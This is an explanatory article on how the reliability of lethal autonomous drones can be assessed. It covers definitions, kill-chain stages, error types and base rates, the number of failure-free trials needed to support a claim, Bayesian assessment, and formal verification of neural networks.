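# What can be known about the reliability of lethal autonomous drones

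## Lethal autonomous systems and what it means for them to be reliable

A lethal autonomous system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Such weapons have existed for decades, mostly as missiles and as guns that defend ships against missiles. Armies now also fly small drones in very large numbers, and because jamming often cuts the radio link between drone and pilot, manufacturers have moved more of the pilot's work into on-board software. Whether anyone should use lethal autonomous systems depends partly on how reliable they are, which is hard to establish for a machine that works out of sight and out of contact and often destroys itself in the attack.

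### Which weapons count

A widely quoted definition comes from Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons. The January 2023 version, as reported by the trade news site DefenseScoop (2023), counts a weapon system as autonomous if, after somebody has activated it, it can choose targets and attack them with no more input from an operator. The definition covers operator-supervised systems, which a person can override but which need nobody's approval to engage targets. The department has a separate class, semi-autonomous weapons, for those that engage only targets a person has selected. According to Just Security, an online forum on law and security, the academic term "human in the loop" roughly means semi-autonomous, and "human on the loop" comes closest to operator-supervised.

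No internationally binding definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system exists. The closest thing to one comes from a group of government experts that adopted a final report by consensus in early September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. The group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others. In substance, the group characterized such a system as a combination of weapons and components that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by the person operating it.

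Shortly before the adoption, according to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair called this a "working characterization" and clarified that whether it covers a system depends on what the system can do, whatever its designers intended. The chair also distinguished between weapons for which people have selected a particular group of targets, such as one formation they have identified, and weapons given only a category within which to find their own targets. Those given only a category are covered. Türkiye's delegate answered that the text was descriptive and left future understandings open. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reported that in November the treaty's review conference gave the experts two years to develop an instrument, but no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

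Many armed drones fall outside all of these definitions. A crew on the ground flies the American MQ-9 Reaper over a data link, and a person selects the target and releases the weapon. In *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, Bareis and Bächle describe drones in general as remote-controlled robots that can do certain subtasks, such as surveillance, on their own.

In terminal guidance, onboard software also steers the drone through the last part of its flight, usually to a target that a person has already chosen. The Ukrainian firm TAF Drones sells a "Last Mile module" for this purpose. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) gives the module as an example of autonomy held in reserve for when jamming cuts the link to the operator. Whether a drone with such a module is a lethal autonomous system depends on what the software is allowed to do once the link is lost. A text of the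 US Department of Defense directive from before the 2023 revision drew the line at target selection. If communications failed, a semi-autonomous system on an unmanned platform was not allowed to engage targets that an authorized operator had not previously selected.

A loitering munition is a drone that searches an area and destroys itself when it strikes a target. The Israeli Harpy circles until it detects an enemy radar's emissions, then dives at the radar. People choose the area and the kind of emitter, but the weapon selects the particular radar, so the Harpy is a lethal autonomous system as well. Other loitering munitions send video to an operator who picks the target, so not every loitering munition is a lethal autonomous system.

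Systems that choose their own targets don't have to loiter or even be drones. The American long-range anti-ship missile LRASM, for example, can single out specific ships in a group, within parameters that people have set in advance. Such systems don't need artificial intelligence either, as News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out. This matters for reliability because an engineer can describe a radar's signal beforehand, but nobody can describe in the same way what a soldier looks like from 80 metres up, half under a tree, in November. Developers therefore train software on example images and hope that the examples were varied enough.

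Wood and colleagues distinguish all these constrained weapons from "full mission autonomy", in which a system receives a broad goal and plans its own attack. The German firm Helsing has tested such software in air combat on a Gripen fighter, with a human on board to supervise. The definitions above also cover much simpler systems, such as a cheap drone that attacks whatever its software labels as a tank.

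Outsiders often cannot tell which kind of weapon carried out an attack, because public information does not always show how far humans were involved. Official statements do not settle the question either. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the Pentagon maintains that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets, while its revised targeting doctrine anticipates systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor them.

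### One mission, stage by stage

Military writers treat an attack as a sequence, called the "kill chain". The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes it as running from acquiring, tracking and identifying possible targets to guiding the weapon onto one of them (CNAS, 2021). Suppose a soldier launches a small loitering munition with a camera to find and destroy armoured vehicles in a five-by-five-kilometre area, and the radio link fails soon after take-off.

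At launch the operator can observe more than at any later point: the battery level, the satellite fix, the results of the built-in tests and the weather overhead. The operator also knows the search area, the type of target and the time limit, having set them. But the operator does not know who is in the search area at that moment, and the latest picture of it may be an hour old.

During the search, an operator with a working link could see the drone's position and video. Without a link, the operator can only estimate the drone's position from its planned route and speed, and cannot tell whether false navigation signals have led it off course.

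In the next step, recognition, the software compares each camera image with patterns it has learned and produces a label and a number, such as "armoured vehicle, 0.87". If the number exceeds a threshold that somebody set beforehand, the attack begins. If the drone has a communications link, a person could check the image and object to the attack. Without a link, no human observes this step, even though this is where the software may mistake a tractor for a target. A failure to recognise a real tank is even harder to notice, because no attack follows.

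The attack takes seconds. The operator may hear an explosion, or see smoke through another drone's camera. The warhead destroys the camera and usually the memory that held the last images, which are the best evidence of what the drone was aiming at.

The next step is battle damage assessment, the attempt to establish what was hit and with what effect. The evidence may come from a second drone, a satellite image, intercepted radio traffic or soldiers on the ground. A burnt-out vehicle in the right place is fairly good evidence of success. If nobody finds anything, the drone may have crashed, run out of power, been shot down or struck something outside the area searched, and the operator cannot tell which happened. More generally, according to A News, the person using such a weapon may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when and where.

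Small failure rates at each stage of a mission add up. If launch, search, recognition and attack each succeed 98% of the time, given that the earlier stages succeeded, all four succeed in about 92% of missions (0.98⁴).

### Distance in space, in time and in communication

People often call such weapons "remote", which conflates three kinds of distance. Distance in space is how far the operator is from the target. Distance in time is how long ago a human last made a decision about the attack. Distance in communication is how much information can pass between operator and weapon, and how quickly.

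A Reaper crew may be thousands of kilometres from the target and still watch it on video and decide to fire seconds before the weapon leaves the aircraft. A soldier whose drone switches to terminal guidance behind a ridge, where communications are jammed, may be only a few kilometres away and have made the last decision seconds earlier, but can no longer communicate with the drone. With a Harpy, the last human decision can come hours before the strike.

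Distance in space matters less for reliability than distance in time or communication. Distance in time matters because the situation can change after the decision to attack. A column of tanks may leave and a bus full of evacuees may take the same road, so a decision that was sound at ten o'clock is wrong by noon. Distance in communication matters because it determines whether anyone can learn of the change and call off the attack.

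### What "reliable" means

The experts' report of September 2026 does not help define reliability. *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), by Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, notes that the report's final version removed references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Engineers define reliability as the probability that a system performs a stated function under stated conditions for a stated time. A percentage is meaningful only if all three are specified. "95% reliable" could refer to reaching the search area, destroying a tank on an empty range in June, or operating over a town for forty minutes without attacking a civilian. The conditions include terrain, weather, targets, bystanders and enemy interference, and a figure measured under one mix of these is weak evidence of reliability under another.

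Published figures about weapons seldom have this form. For example, South Korea's Cheongeom anti-tank missile has an algorithm that can lock onto fixed targets without the operator in an emergency, and it is advertised as having learned from more than 800,000 image frames. Wood and colleagues calculate that this equals 3.7 to 9.25 hours of footage at ordinary video speeds, and they question whether that is enough. The conversion is a little unfair, since well-chosen stills can show far more variety than continuous film. But neither figure gives the probability that the missile will hit or spare anything.

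Accuracy is a narrower property than reliability. A munition's accuracy usually means how close it lands to its aim point, and recognition software's accuracy usually means the share of images it labels correctly. A drone can land within a metre of its aim point every time and still be unreliable because it aims at the wrong vehicle.

Predictability is how well someone can say in advance what the system will do in a particular situation. A drone that always fails in fog is predictable in those conditions but unreliable. A drone that nearly always destroys some valid target in its area may be highly reliable even though nobody can predict which target it will strike or when. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which acts as guardian of the laws of war, wants states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons, so a high success rate alone would not make a weapon acceptable under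 its proposal.

Calibration is the match between the confidence that software reports and how often it is right. Of 1,000 objects that the software labels "armoured vehicle" with a confidence of 0.9, about 900 should be armoured vehicles. If only 700 are, the software is overconfident, and a threshold of 0.9 gives much less protection than the person who set it believed. Software that reports a confidence of 0.6 and is right 60% of the time is well calibrated, but it is too inaccurate to be a good basis for an attack.

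### Missed targets and false engagements

A single success rate does not distinguish between two errors with different consequences. A miss is a failure to find or hit a target that was there. It wastes a drone and may leave soldiers exposed to the tank the drone should have stopped. A false engagement is an attack on a person or object that was not a lawful or intended target, and it may kill civilians, such as a family in a car.

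A system can rarely miss a target and still often attack the wrong objects. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 vehicles are tanks and the rest are civilian, and that software labels 99% of each group correctly. It finds 99 of the tanks, but it also labels 99 of the 9,900 civilian vehicles as tanks. Half of the 198 vehicles it would attack are therefore civilian, because civilian vehicles so outnumber tanks. Software that never labelled anything a tank would also be 99% accurate on these vehicles and would cause no false engagements, but it would miss every tank.

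Designers can reduce one type of error by moving the confidence threshold, but this increases the other. A drone with a higher threshold will attack fewer tractors by mistake but miss more tanks. Testers therefore need to measure the two error rates separately, using different objects. A test on a range with only ten tanks can show how often the drone misses a tank, but almost nothing about how often it would attack a bus.

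The law requires more than avoiding misses and false engagements as defined above. Attackers must also avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions, as A News notes. A strike that hits a correctly recognized tank makes neither error, but it may still be unlawful if the tank is parked beside a full shelter.

### The average mission and this mission

General reliability is the long-run success rate of a type of system across a range of missions. Single-mission reliability is the probability that a particular system succeeds on a particular mission, given the conditions it will meet.

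Suppose a drone succeeds on 99.9% of its missions in clear weather and 90.9% of its missions in snow, and that nine missions in ten take place in clear weather and the rest in snow. Its general reliability is 0.9 × 0.999 + 0.1 × 0.909 = 0.99, so the manufacturer can truthfully advertise 99%. Out of 1,000 missions, about ten fail, one of the 900 in clear weather and nine of the 100 in snow. The advertised figure is therefore the wrong one for a commander facing a snowstorm, where the drone's probability of failure is about one in eleven.

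The average also changes when the same drone is used in different conditions. If the front shifts north and six in ten missions take place in snow, general reliability falls to 94.5%. A commander who grounds the drone whenever it snows gets 99.9% reliability from the same drone, which fits the philosopher Nathan Wood's argument that reliability depends partly on the user.

Snow is an easy case because anyone can see it and the example includes the numbers. A real mission combines many conditions, such as wet snow, dusk, a target under white netting, and a new type of jammer. A more exact description of the mission is closer to the case that matters, but fewer past missions match it. Philosophers of probability call this the reference class problem. In practice, a commander relies either on a well-supported average over missions unlike this one or on a guess from the few that resemble it.

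Evidence about the reliability of lethal autonomous drones has to show how often they fail and under which conditions, with misses and false engagements counted separately. Trials and combat records can help show this if someone counted the failures.

The same nine failures in snow could come from flakes on the lens, a battery that weakens in the cold or software trained only on summer images, and each cause would produce failures in different places. The Pentagon's 2012 directive, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), listed many causes that could lead to "unintended engagements", including human error, malfunctions, degraded communications, coding errors and enemy cyber attacks.

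Whether a drone is failing now is a separate question from how often it fails and why. An operator may know that the drone fails once in eleven flights in snow because of ice on the lens, and still be unable to tell whether the drone that left twenty minutes ago has ice on its lens.

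## What sampling and mathematical proof can establish before use

Before anyone uses a lethal autonomous drone, its developers can test it many times and count the failures, or prove mathematically that its software never does a particular thing. Tests can cover the whole machine, including parts that nobody fully understands, but they only put a limit on how often it fails. A proof covers every case within a stated range, but only for behaviour that can be described mathematically.

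### How many clean trials a claim needs

Suppose a drone has a probability p of a false engagement on each trial mission. The chance that one trial passes without a false engagement is 1 − p, and the chance that n independent trials all do is (1 − p)ⁿ. A developer who wants to claim a rate below p has to make this chance small, because otherwise a drone that fails at rate p could easily have produced the same clean record by luck. Statisticians write α for the largest chance of such luck that they will accept, usually 5%, and call 1 − α the confidence level. The requirement is (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α, and taking logarithms gives

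n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − p).

At 95% confidence, the formula gives these numbers:

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

For small rates the answer is close to 3/p, so a claim that is ten times stronger needs ten times as many trials.

The 95% means that a drone that fails at or above the stated rate would pass the test at most 5% of the time. It is easily misread as the probability that the drone's failure rate is below the stated one. If twenty firms each submit a drone that fails on exactly 1% of missions, about one of the drones will get through 299 trials without a failure and appear more reliable than it is.

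The numbers also apply only if the drone never fails during the trials. A developer who plans from the start to tolerate one failure needs 473 trials instead of 299 to rule out a failure rate of 1%. Each trial must also give the drone a chance to fail in the way being tested, so a flight with no civilian vehicle in view is no evidence about whether the drone would attack one.

### What the formula assumes

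The formula holds if the trials are independent, they sample the conditions the drone will meet in use, and the drone doesn't change afterwards, but all three assumptions are doubtful in war.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a program's reliability can be stated only for a particular environment. They knew of no way to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another, because nobody could measure how demanding an environment is for software. Engineers can test a bridge by increasing the load until it bends, but software has no equivalent single load because it tends to fail on unusual combinations of events.

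An enemy makes this worse because, unlike snow, it can look for the software's mistakes and exploit them. Suppose that a drone's software fails to recognise a tank with logs strapped along its gun barrel, and that one tank in 1,000 on the test range had logs like this. The developer measures a miss rate of 0.1%. If the enemy finds out, every one of its tanks may carry logs within a week, and the drone will miss nearly every tank. Enemy action can also raise the rate of false engagements, for example when a retreating army moves its trucks onto a road full of refugees. Researchers can measure the effect of such a distribution shift for conditions they have thought of, but the trial-number formula contains no term for it.

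Software updates break the assumption that the drone stays the same. Tests support a reliability claim only if they use the version of the software that the claim covers, according to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021). A repair that removes a known fault can introduce a new one, and Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a program. The only way they see to gain confidence in a repair is to run the repaired software for a long time without a failure. A manufacturer that updates its recogniser every month and wants to support a claimed failure rate of 0.1% for each version would have to fly about 100 failure-free trials a day.

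Thirty drones that fly over the same field on the same afternoon don't provide thirty independent tests of the recogniser, because all drones of a type run the same software and will tend to make the same mistake about the same tractor. Suppose the software mislabels vehicles only in a certain kind of haze, which occurs on one day in a hundred, and that on a hazy day one mission in ten ends in a false engagement. Over the year, the rate is 0.1% per mission. A developer who flies all 2,995 trials on one day has a 99% chance of clear air and a perfect record, although under the formula, which assumes independent trials, a drone this bad would have only a 5% chance of one. If the trials are spread over 30 days, there is still a 74% chance of never encountering the haze. It takes 299 different days to have a 95% chance of encountering it at least once, so the number of days matters much more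 here than the number of flights.

Statisticians can drop the assumption that test runs are independent if they replace it with another. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) uses a separate probability of failure for a run that follows a failure. An assessor then has to state how confident they are that failures come in clusters. This is more honest than assuming independence, but the assessor needs a basis for that confidence.

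### Few targets among many vehicles

A failure rate per mission also depends on how many chances to fail a mission contains. Suppose a drone passes over 1,000 vehicles, of which 20 are lawful targets, and that its recogniser flags 95% of targets and 2% of other vehicles. It flags 19 of the 20 targets. It also flags 2% of the other 980, which is about 20, so slightly more than half of its flags are wrong. Bayes' theorem gives the same answer as a probability that a flagged vehicle is a target:

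(0.95 × 0.02) / (0.95 × 0.02 + 0.02 × 0.98) ≈ 0.49.

The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how many of the vehicles are targets. On a test range where 500 of 1,000 vehicles are targets, a recogniser that correctly flags 475 and wrongly flags 10 is right in 98% of its flags. In a district where two of 1,000 vehicles are targets, the same recogniser with the same error rates is right in about 9%. A commander therefore needs an estimate of the share of vehicles on the roads that are targets, as well as the recogniser's rates of missed targets and false flags.

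To reduce wrong flags to one for every 19 correct ones in the original example, the developer would have to cut the rate of wrong flags from 2% to 0.1%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 0.1%, the developer would have to test the system on 2,995 non-target vehicles without a single wrong flag. These must be different vehicles in different scenes, because 2,995 video frames of one parked tractor are closer to one trial than to 2,995.

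### Risk over many missions

Small risks accumulate as an army repeats a mission. If each mission has a 0.1% chance of a false engagement and missions are independent, the chance of at least one false engagement over 1,000 missions is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. Over 10,000 missions, at least one is practically certain.

The same arithmetic shows how much testing a large fleet needs. Suppose an army wants the chance of any false engagement in 1,000 missions to stay below 5%. The rate per mission then has to be below about 0.005%, and demonstrating that at 95% confidence takes about 58,400 failure-free trials. For any number of missions, the same limit and confidence level require about 58 failure-free trials per planned mission, so 100,000 missions would require about 5.8 million. Running 58 trials per mission is conceivable for an expensive missile that an army fires a few dozen times, but hardly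 for a cheap drone that it uses by the thousand.

The 63% figure holds only if failures are independent from one mission to the next, which is unlikely for drones that share software and fly together. In the haze example, an army that launches 1,000 drones on a single day has a 99% chance of no false engagements and a 1% chance of haze, which would cause about 100. The average is still one per 1,000 missions, but the chance of at least one false engagement falls from 63% to about 1%. If the day is hazy, however, all 100 or so could happen in one afternoon, perhaps before anyone can work out what is happening. Human pilots also make mistakes, but large numbers of them do not normally make the same mistake on the same day.

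A possible remedy is to install several recognisers, built by different teams, and let the drone attack only if most of them agree. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers three programs that decide by majority vote, each of which gives a wrong answer once in a million runs. If their errors are independent, at least two will be wrong on the same run about three times in a trillion. At one run per second, the chance of a system failure within an hour is then about one in 100 million. If the errors are not independent, that chance could be as high as about 1%.

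Experiments suggest that the errors aren't independent. Butler and Finelli describe one by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of the same program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one version fail is probably hard for another too. A tractor half under a tree, for example, is likely to be hard for every recogniser. Littlewood and Strigini read the experiments as showing that voting still helps, but much less than you would expect from multiplying the error rates.

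Testing is also a hard way to find out how much running several versions of the software improves reliability. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and joint failures occur once in ten million hours. A tester who ran the system for a hundred years would most likely see no joint failure, and might then conclude that the versions fail independently and claim that the system is several hundred times more reliable than it is.

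### Claims that no test programme can support

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, wrote about software on which lives depend, such as flight control. They considered a requirement of at most one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, which implies a mean time to failure of about ten billion hours. Even a test that stops at the first failure would last an average of 1.14 million years with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

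Fixing faults as testing finds them doesn't solve the problem, because the faults that remain are the ones that rarely cause failures. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which removing six bugs brought one program's failure probability below 0.1% per input. They extended the trend to the failure probability they required and calculated that finding the last bug they needed to remove would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini saw a similar pattern in a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

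In 2016, Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* applied the trial-number formula to self-driving cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Measuring the rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same fleet. Safer machines need longer tests because their failures are rarer. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a few million miles without an injury would be enough to bound the injury rate.

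Despite these results, tests of drones can still be useful. A drone that makes a false engagement on 0.1% of its forty-minute missions fails about 1.5 times in 1,000 hours of flight, and Butler and Finelli class anything above one failure in 1,000 hours as low reliability. A developer who can run 2,995 realistic trials can support a claim at that level. Testing becomes difficult if people demand the reliability of an airliner, or if the fleet is large. Aviation's limit is one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, and Littlewood and Strigini calculate that even this leaves a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over thirty years.

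Developers can test faster by running the recogniser on stored images instead of flying the drone. Butler and Finelli accept that accelerated testing can help in principle, if a system handles few inputs in use and testers can run it much faster than real time. They add that testers must also determine whether each answer is right. For a recogniser, that requires knowing what was in every image. The images also cover only the places where someone took them, so a developer may gain a million images and still have very little evidence about how the recogniser would perform in a particular valley in winter.

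### Adding what people knew before the trials

A developer usually knows something about a drone before testing it, such as how earlier models performed. Bayesian statistics combines this knowledge with test results. An assessor starts with a prior distribution, which describes how likely each possible failure rate is thought to be before the trials, and then updates it to give more weight to the rates that best fit the results.

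Littlewood and Strigini consider an assessor who starts with no knowledge of a system's reliability. They show that after a failure-free period t₀, the chance of getting through a further period t without a failure is t₀ / (t₀ + t). A thousand hours without a failure therefore give a 50% chance of another thousand. Counted in missions, a 95% chance that the next 1,000 are failure-free requires about 19,000 failure-free missions beforehand. This is less than the 58,400 above because it is based on an average over the possible failure rates, while the 58,400 is set to limit the chance that a bad drone passes by luck.

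Stronger prior knowledge can reduce the number of trials needed, but it has to be justified. When tests produce few failures or none, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior, and *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that convenient assumptions about it risk "dangerously unsound reasoning". The paper instead uses conservative Bayesian inference, which doesn't require a complete prior. In the version in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), an assessor might say only that they are 80% confident the failure rate is below one in 1,000. Of all the prior distributions that fit this statement, the method uses the one that gives the most pessimistic conclusion.

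Suppose an assessor wants to be 95% confident that a drone's false-engagement rate is at most 0.1%, and already has some confidence that it is at most 0.01%. The most pessimistic prior puts all of that confidence at exactly 0.01%, and the rest just above 0.1%, where a bad drone would be hardest to catch. The number of clean trials then depends on the initial confidence:

| Confidence before testing that the rate is at most 0.01% | Clean trials needed |
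|---|---|
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 80% | 1,731 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 95% | 0 |

An assessor whose prior belief is 95% needs no trials, because that belief is already strong enough. At 50%, the assessor needs slightly more than the 2,995 trials of the ordinary formula. So the method saves testing only for someone with good reasons for confidence, and these are hard to find for recognition software. A developer's record might provide one. If a development method has succeeded on all of n earlier projects, Littlewood and Strigini give its chance of succeeding on the next, starting from ignorance, as (n + 1) / (n + 2). Eight successes would justify a prior belief of 90%. But showing by trials that the eight earlier drones met the 0.01% limit would have taken 29,956 trials without a failure for each drone. The new drone would also have to resemble the old ones in whatever ways matter, and Littlewood and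 Strigini knew of no way to measure that resemblance.

Researchers have since extended the method to systems that change. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes work that carries evidence over from before a software update, on the assumption that the update was an improvement. It also describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which a developer puts a few vehicles on the road and adds more as failure-free operation accumulates. An army could do something similar by first using a drone far from civilians, but its record there would be weak evidence of how it would perform in towns. The method also depends on knowing which missions were failure-free. A car's owner will usually notice a crash, but an army may not know whether a drone that destroyed itself out of contact hit a tank or a bus. If the army counts every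 such mission as a success, it will become confident in the drone without evidence.

### Proving instead of sampling

Formal verification tries to avoid sampling. Engineers start from a specification, a statement of what the system must or must not do. They translate it into a property, a mathematical statement about the software's inputs and outputs. A computer program then tries to prove that the property holds for every input in a stated range, or to find a counterexample, an input for which it fails.

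The classic neural-network example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Katz and colleagues published ten properties for it in 2017, and verification tools still compete on them. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes the system as 45 small networks. Each takes five numbers that describe the state of the aircraft and scores five pieces of advice about turning, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score. A property might require that whenever another aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching, "no turn needed" does not have the lowest score. This property covers infinitely many situations, so nobody could test them all.

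A tool can still cover them all by calculating with ranges instead of single numbers. Suppose a unit of a network computes twice its first input minus its second, and replaces negative results with zero. If the first input lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and the second between 0.1 and 0.3, one calculation proves that the result lies between 0.5 and 1.1 for every input in those ranges. The tool passes the resulting ranges from layer to layer until it reaches the output.

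The ranges can be too wide, though. If the network subtracts two quantities that are always equal and lie between 0 and 1, the true difference is always 0, but simple range arithmetic gives a range from −1 to 1. The tool can narrow this to between −0.5 and 0.5 by splitting the input range in half and examining each half separately, and it can split again if necessary. In a large network the number of pieces can become enormous, which is a main reason proofs take so long.

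The original ACAS Xu checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. At the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 combinations of network and property, with a limit of about two minutes per combination. They proved that the property held in 139 and found counterexamples in the other 47. The counterexamples are arguably as useful as the proofs, since each is a concrete situation in which the network violates the property.

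### What tools could prove in 2026

An ACAS Xu network has only five inputs and about 13,000 parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. A drone's recogniser takes a camera image as input, and image networks are much harder to verify. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports that eight teams took part that year. The competition grew to thirteen ranked tools in 2026, and the best one settled 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track. But most of the networks were small, or the properties were narrow.

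For image networks, the usual property is local robustness. The tool takes one photograph with a known label and tries to prove that the label stays the same if every pixel changes by up to some small amount. In one set of tests on 32-by-32-pixel images, with networks of 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, the best tool proved 127 of 200 cases, found counterexamples to 33 and left 40 undecided. The tool's developers compiled this set and left out images that a simpler method could already handle, so the tool would do better on an ordinary selection. The competition also includes a network with 138 million parameters, but some of the properties tested on it involve a change to a single pixel. The vision transformers, a more recent type of image network, had at most 76,000 parameters because their designers made them shallow and narrow to suit the tools.

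Developers can train a network so that proofs about it become easier, but it may then recognise less. One such network labelled 83.5% of its test images correctly, and the tool could prove robustness to changes of up to 2 brightness levels out of 255 for 66.0% of them. For changes of up to 8 levels, which a person can barely see, a network of the same design labelled 57.2% correctly, and the tool could prove robustness for 35.5%. A network that is right 57% of the time is too inaccurate to use as a weapon sight, whatever its developers can prove about it.

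Even a perfect score would cover only very small changes. Another set of tests uses a moving camera, like a drone's, but in an example from Ladner and colleagues it moves by only a hundredth of a millimetre. When a tank turns sideways or disappears behind a bush, the image changes far more than any of these proofs cover. Researchers can also have a second network generate realistic variations, such as slanted handwriting, and then prove that the recogniser handles every variation the second network can produce. Somebody still has to check whether these include the ones that occur in the world.

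The closest match to a drone's software is a simplified version of YOLO, a network that finds objects in an image and draws boxes around them. It works on images of 52 by 52 pixels. The property to be proved is that at least one box still correctly identifies the object after any small change to the image. If a drone's developers proved this for an image of a tank, they would know that no small change to that image could make the network miss the tank. The proof would not rule out false engagements, because the network could still draw a second box around a nearby car and label it a tank.

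Proofs can also be wrong. Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one incorrect verdict or claimed a counterexample without supplying a valid one. The highest total was 955 cases, partly because of a late bug, and the winning tool had one case. The organisers hope eventually to require tools to output their proofs, so that a separate program could check them. Computers round numbers, so the same network can give slightly different results on different machines. The organisers standardised the versions of the software that checked counterexamples, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases may still give different results on another set-up. A drone's on-board chip may round differently from the computer that ran the proof.

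### "Do not enter this area" and "do not attack a civilian"

Even if faster tools could verify larger networks, the question of what to prove would remain. Littlewood and Strigini considered this the more fundamental problem in 1993, because a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its environment, and that description may not match the world.

The rule "Do not enter this area" translates well into a mathematical property. The area is a polygon on a map, the drone's position is a few numbers, and the position must stay outside the polygon throughout the mission. Engineers also have to describe how the drone moves, how strong the wind can be and how far off the navigation system can be, and then add a margin. Verification tools can already handle problems of about this size. In one set of tests in the 2026 competition, they had to determine whether a control system whose state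 is described by two to six numbers always stays within safe limits if it starts within them. Three tools settled all twelve cases.

The proof that the drone will stay outside the polygon holds only if its assumptions do. If an enemy sends false navigation signals, the drone may enter the polygon while its estimated position remains outside. But engineers can state the assumption, "the position error is at most 30 metres", and test it separately. A runtime monitor could also check during the flight for signs that the assumption no longer holds.

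"Do not attack a civilian" could be written in the same form: for every image x, if x shows a civilian, the output is not "attack". The difficulty is the condition "x shows a civilian". To a computer, x is a long list of brightness values, and nobody can write down which lists show a civilian.

Developers could train another network to detect civilians and use its output as the definition of a civilian. A tool might then prove that the drone never attacks anything the detector has flagged. That proof could be useful, but it wouldn't show whether the detector classifies real people correctly. Testing that would again require sampling, with the same problems of haze, logs and unfamiliar valleys.

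Better image recognition would not fully solve this either, because whether someone is a civilian is partly a legal question about what that person is and does. From 80 metres up, in poor light, a farmer with an irrigation pipe on his shoulder could look identical to a fighter carrying a mortar barrel to his unit. Software that relies only on the image must classify both men the same way, so it will be wrong about one of them. Higher resolution would separate some such pairs, and longer video would separate more. But a soldier who surrendered a minute before the drone arrived may look like one who is resting, because the camera never recorded the surrender.

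Designers can replace the rule with a narrower one that they can state, such as "attack only emitters on these radar frequencies", "never attack after the fortieth minute" or "never attack outside this box". A drone that obeys all of these may still kill civilians, for instance if the radar stands beside a clinic, and narrow rules also make it miss more targets. But by limiting what the drone encounters, they can raise the share of correct flags from a recogniser that nobody can verify. Suppose a proven boundary keeps the recogniser that flags 95% of targets and 2% of other vehicles away from the main road, so that it meets the same 20 targets but only 80 other vehicles. It still flags 19 targets but only one or two other vehicles, so about 92% of its flags are right, up from 49%. The recogniser's error rates have not changed, so that share will fall if traffic moves off the main road into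 the drone's area.

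## What trials and target-recognition experiments show

Armies test weapons in stages, beginning with components and simulations and ending with soldiers on a range. Later stages are more realistic but usually allow fewer trials, so the tests most like a real mission produce the least evidence. In 2026 several companies released accounts of armed drones that found or struck targets largely by themselves, but most described a single event with a handful of drones. One American competition included nearly 1,900 flights, with military operators at the controls.

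### From components to operational trials

Engineers first test the parts separately. They run the target-recognition software on stored images, chill the battery and feed false signals to the navigation receiver. These tests are cheap and easy to repeat, and they show which part failed. But they miss faults that arise when an error in one part causes an error in another.

Software from the Swedish firm Scaleout Systems shows how testing a drone's components separately can miss an error. Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) explains that the drone has no distance sensor, so the software estimates an object's distance from its size in the image and the known size of objects of that type. If the camera's focal length equals 1,000 pixels and a vehicle three metres tall is 30 pixels tall in the image, the distance is 1,000 × 3 / 30 = 100 metres. A car 1.5 metres tall and 50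 metres away is also 30 pixels tall in the image, so if the recogniser mistakes it for that vehicle, the software places it at 100 metres. The distance formula would pass its own test, and the recogniser's test would record one wrong label. Only a test of both together would show that the drone had marked a target 50 metres behind the car.

Simulation lets developers fly the whole system through thousands of missions, including ones too dangerous to stage. US Navy captain Todd Keith explains in Naval Aviation News (2025) that mixing virtual aircraft with cheap live ones lets the service evaluate missions with several aircraft at a fraction of the cost of a full live exercise. The Navy can also start before the aircraft exist. However, an aircraft that doesn't exist yet can fail only in ways that somebody put into the simulation. For example, the simulated flights will never include wet snow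 sticking to a lens if nobody modelled it.

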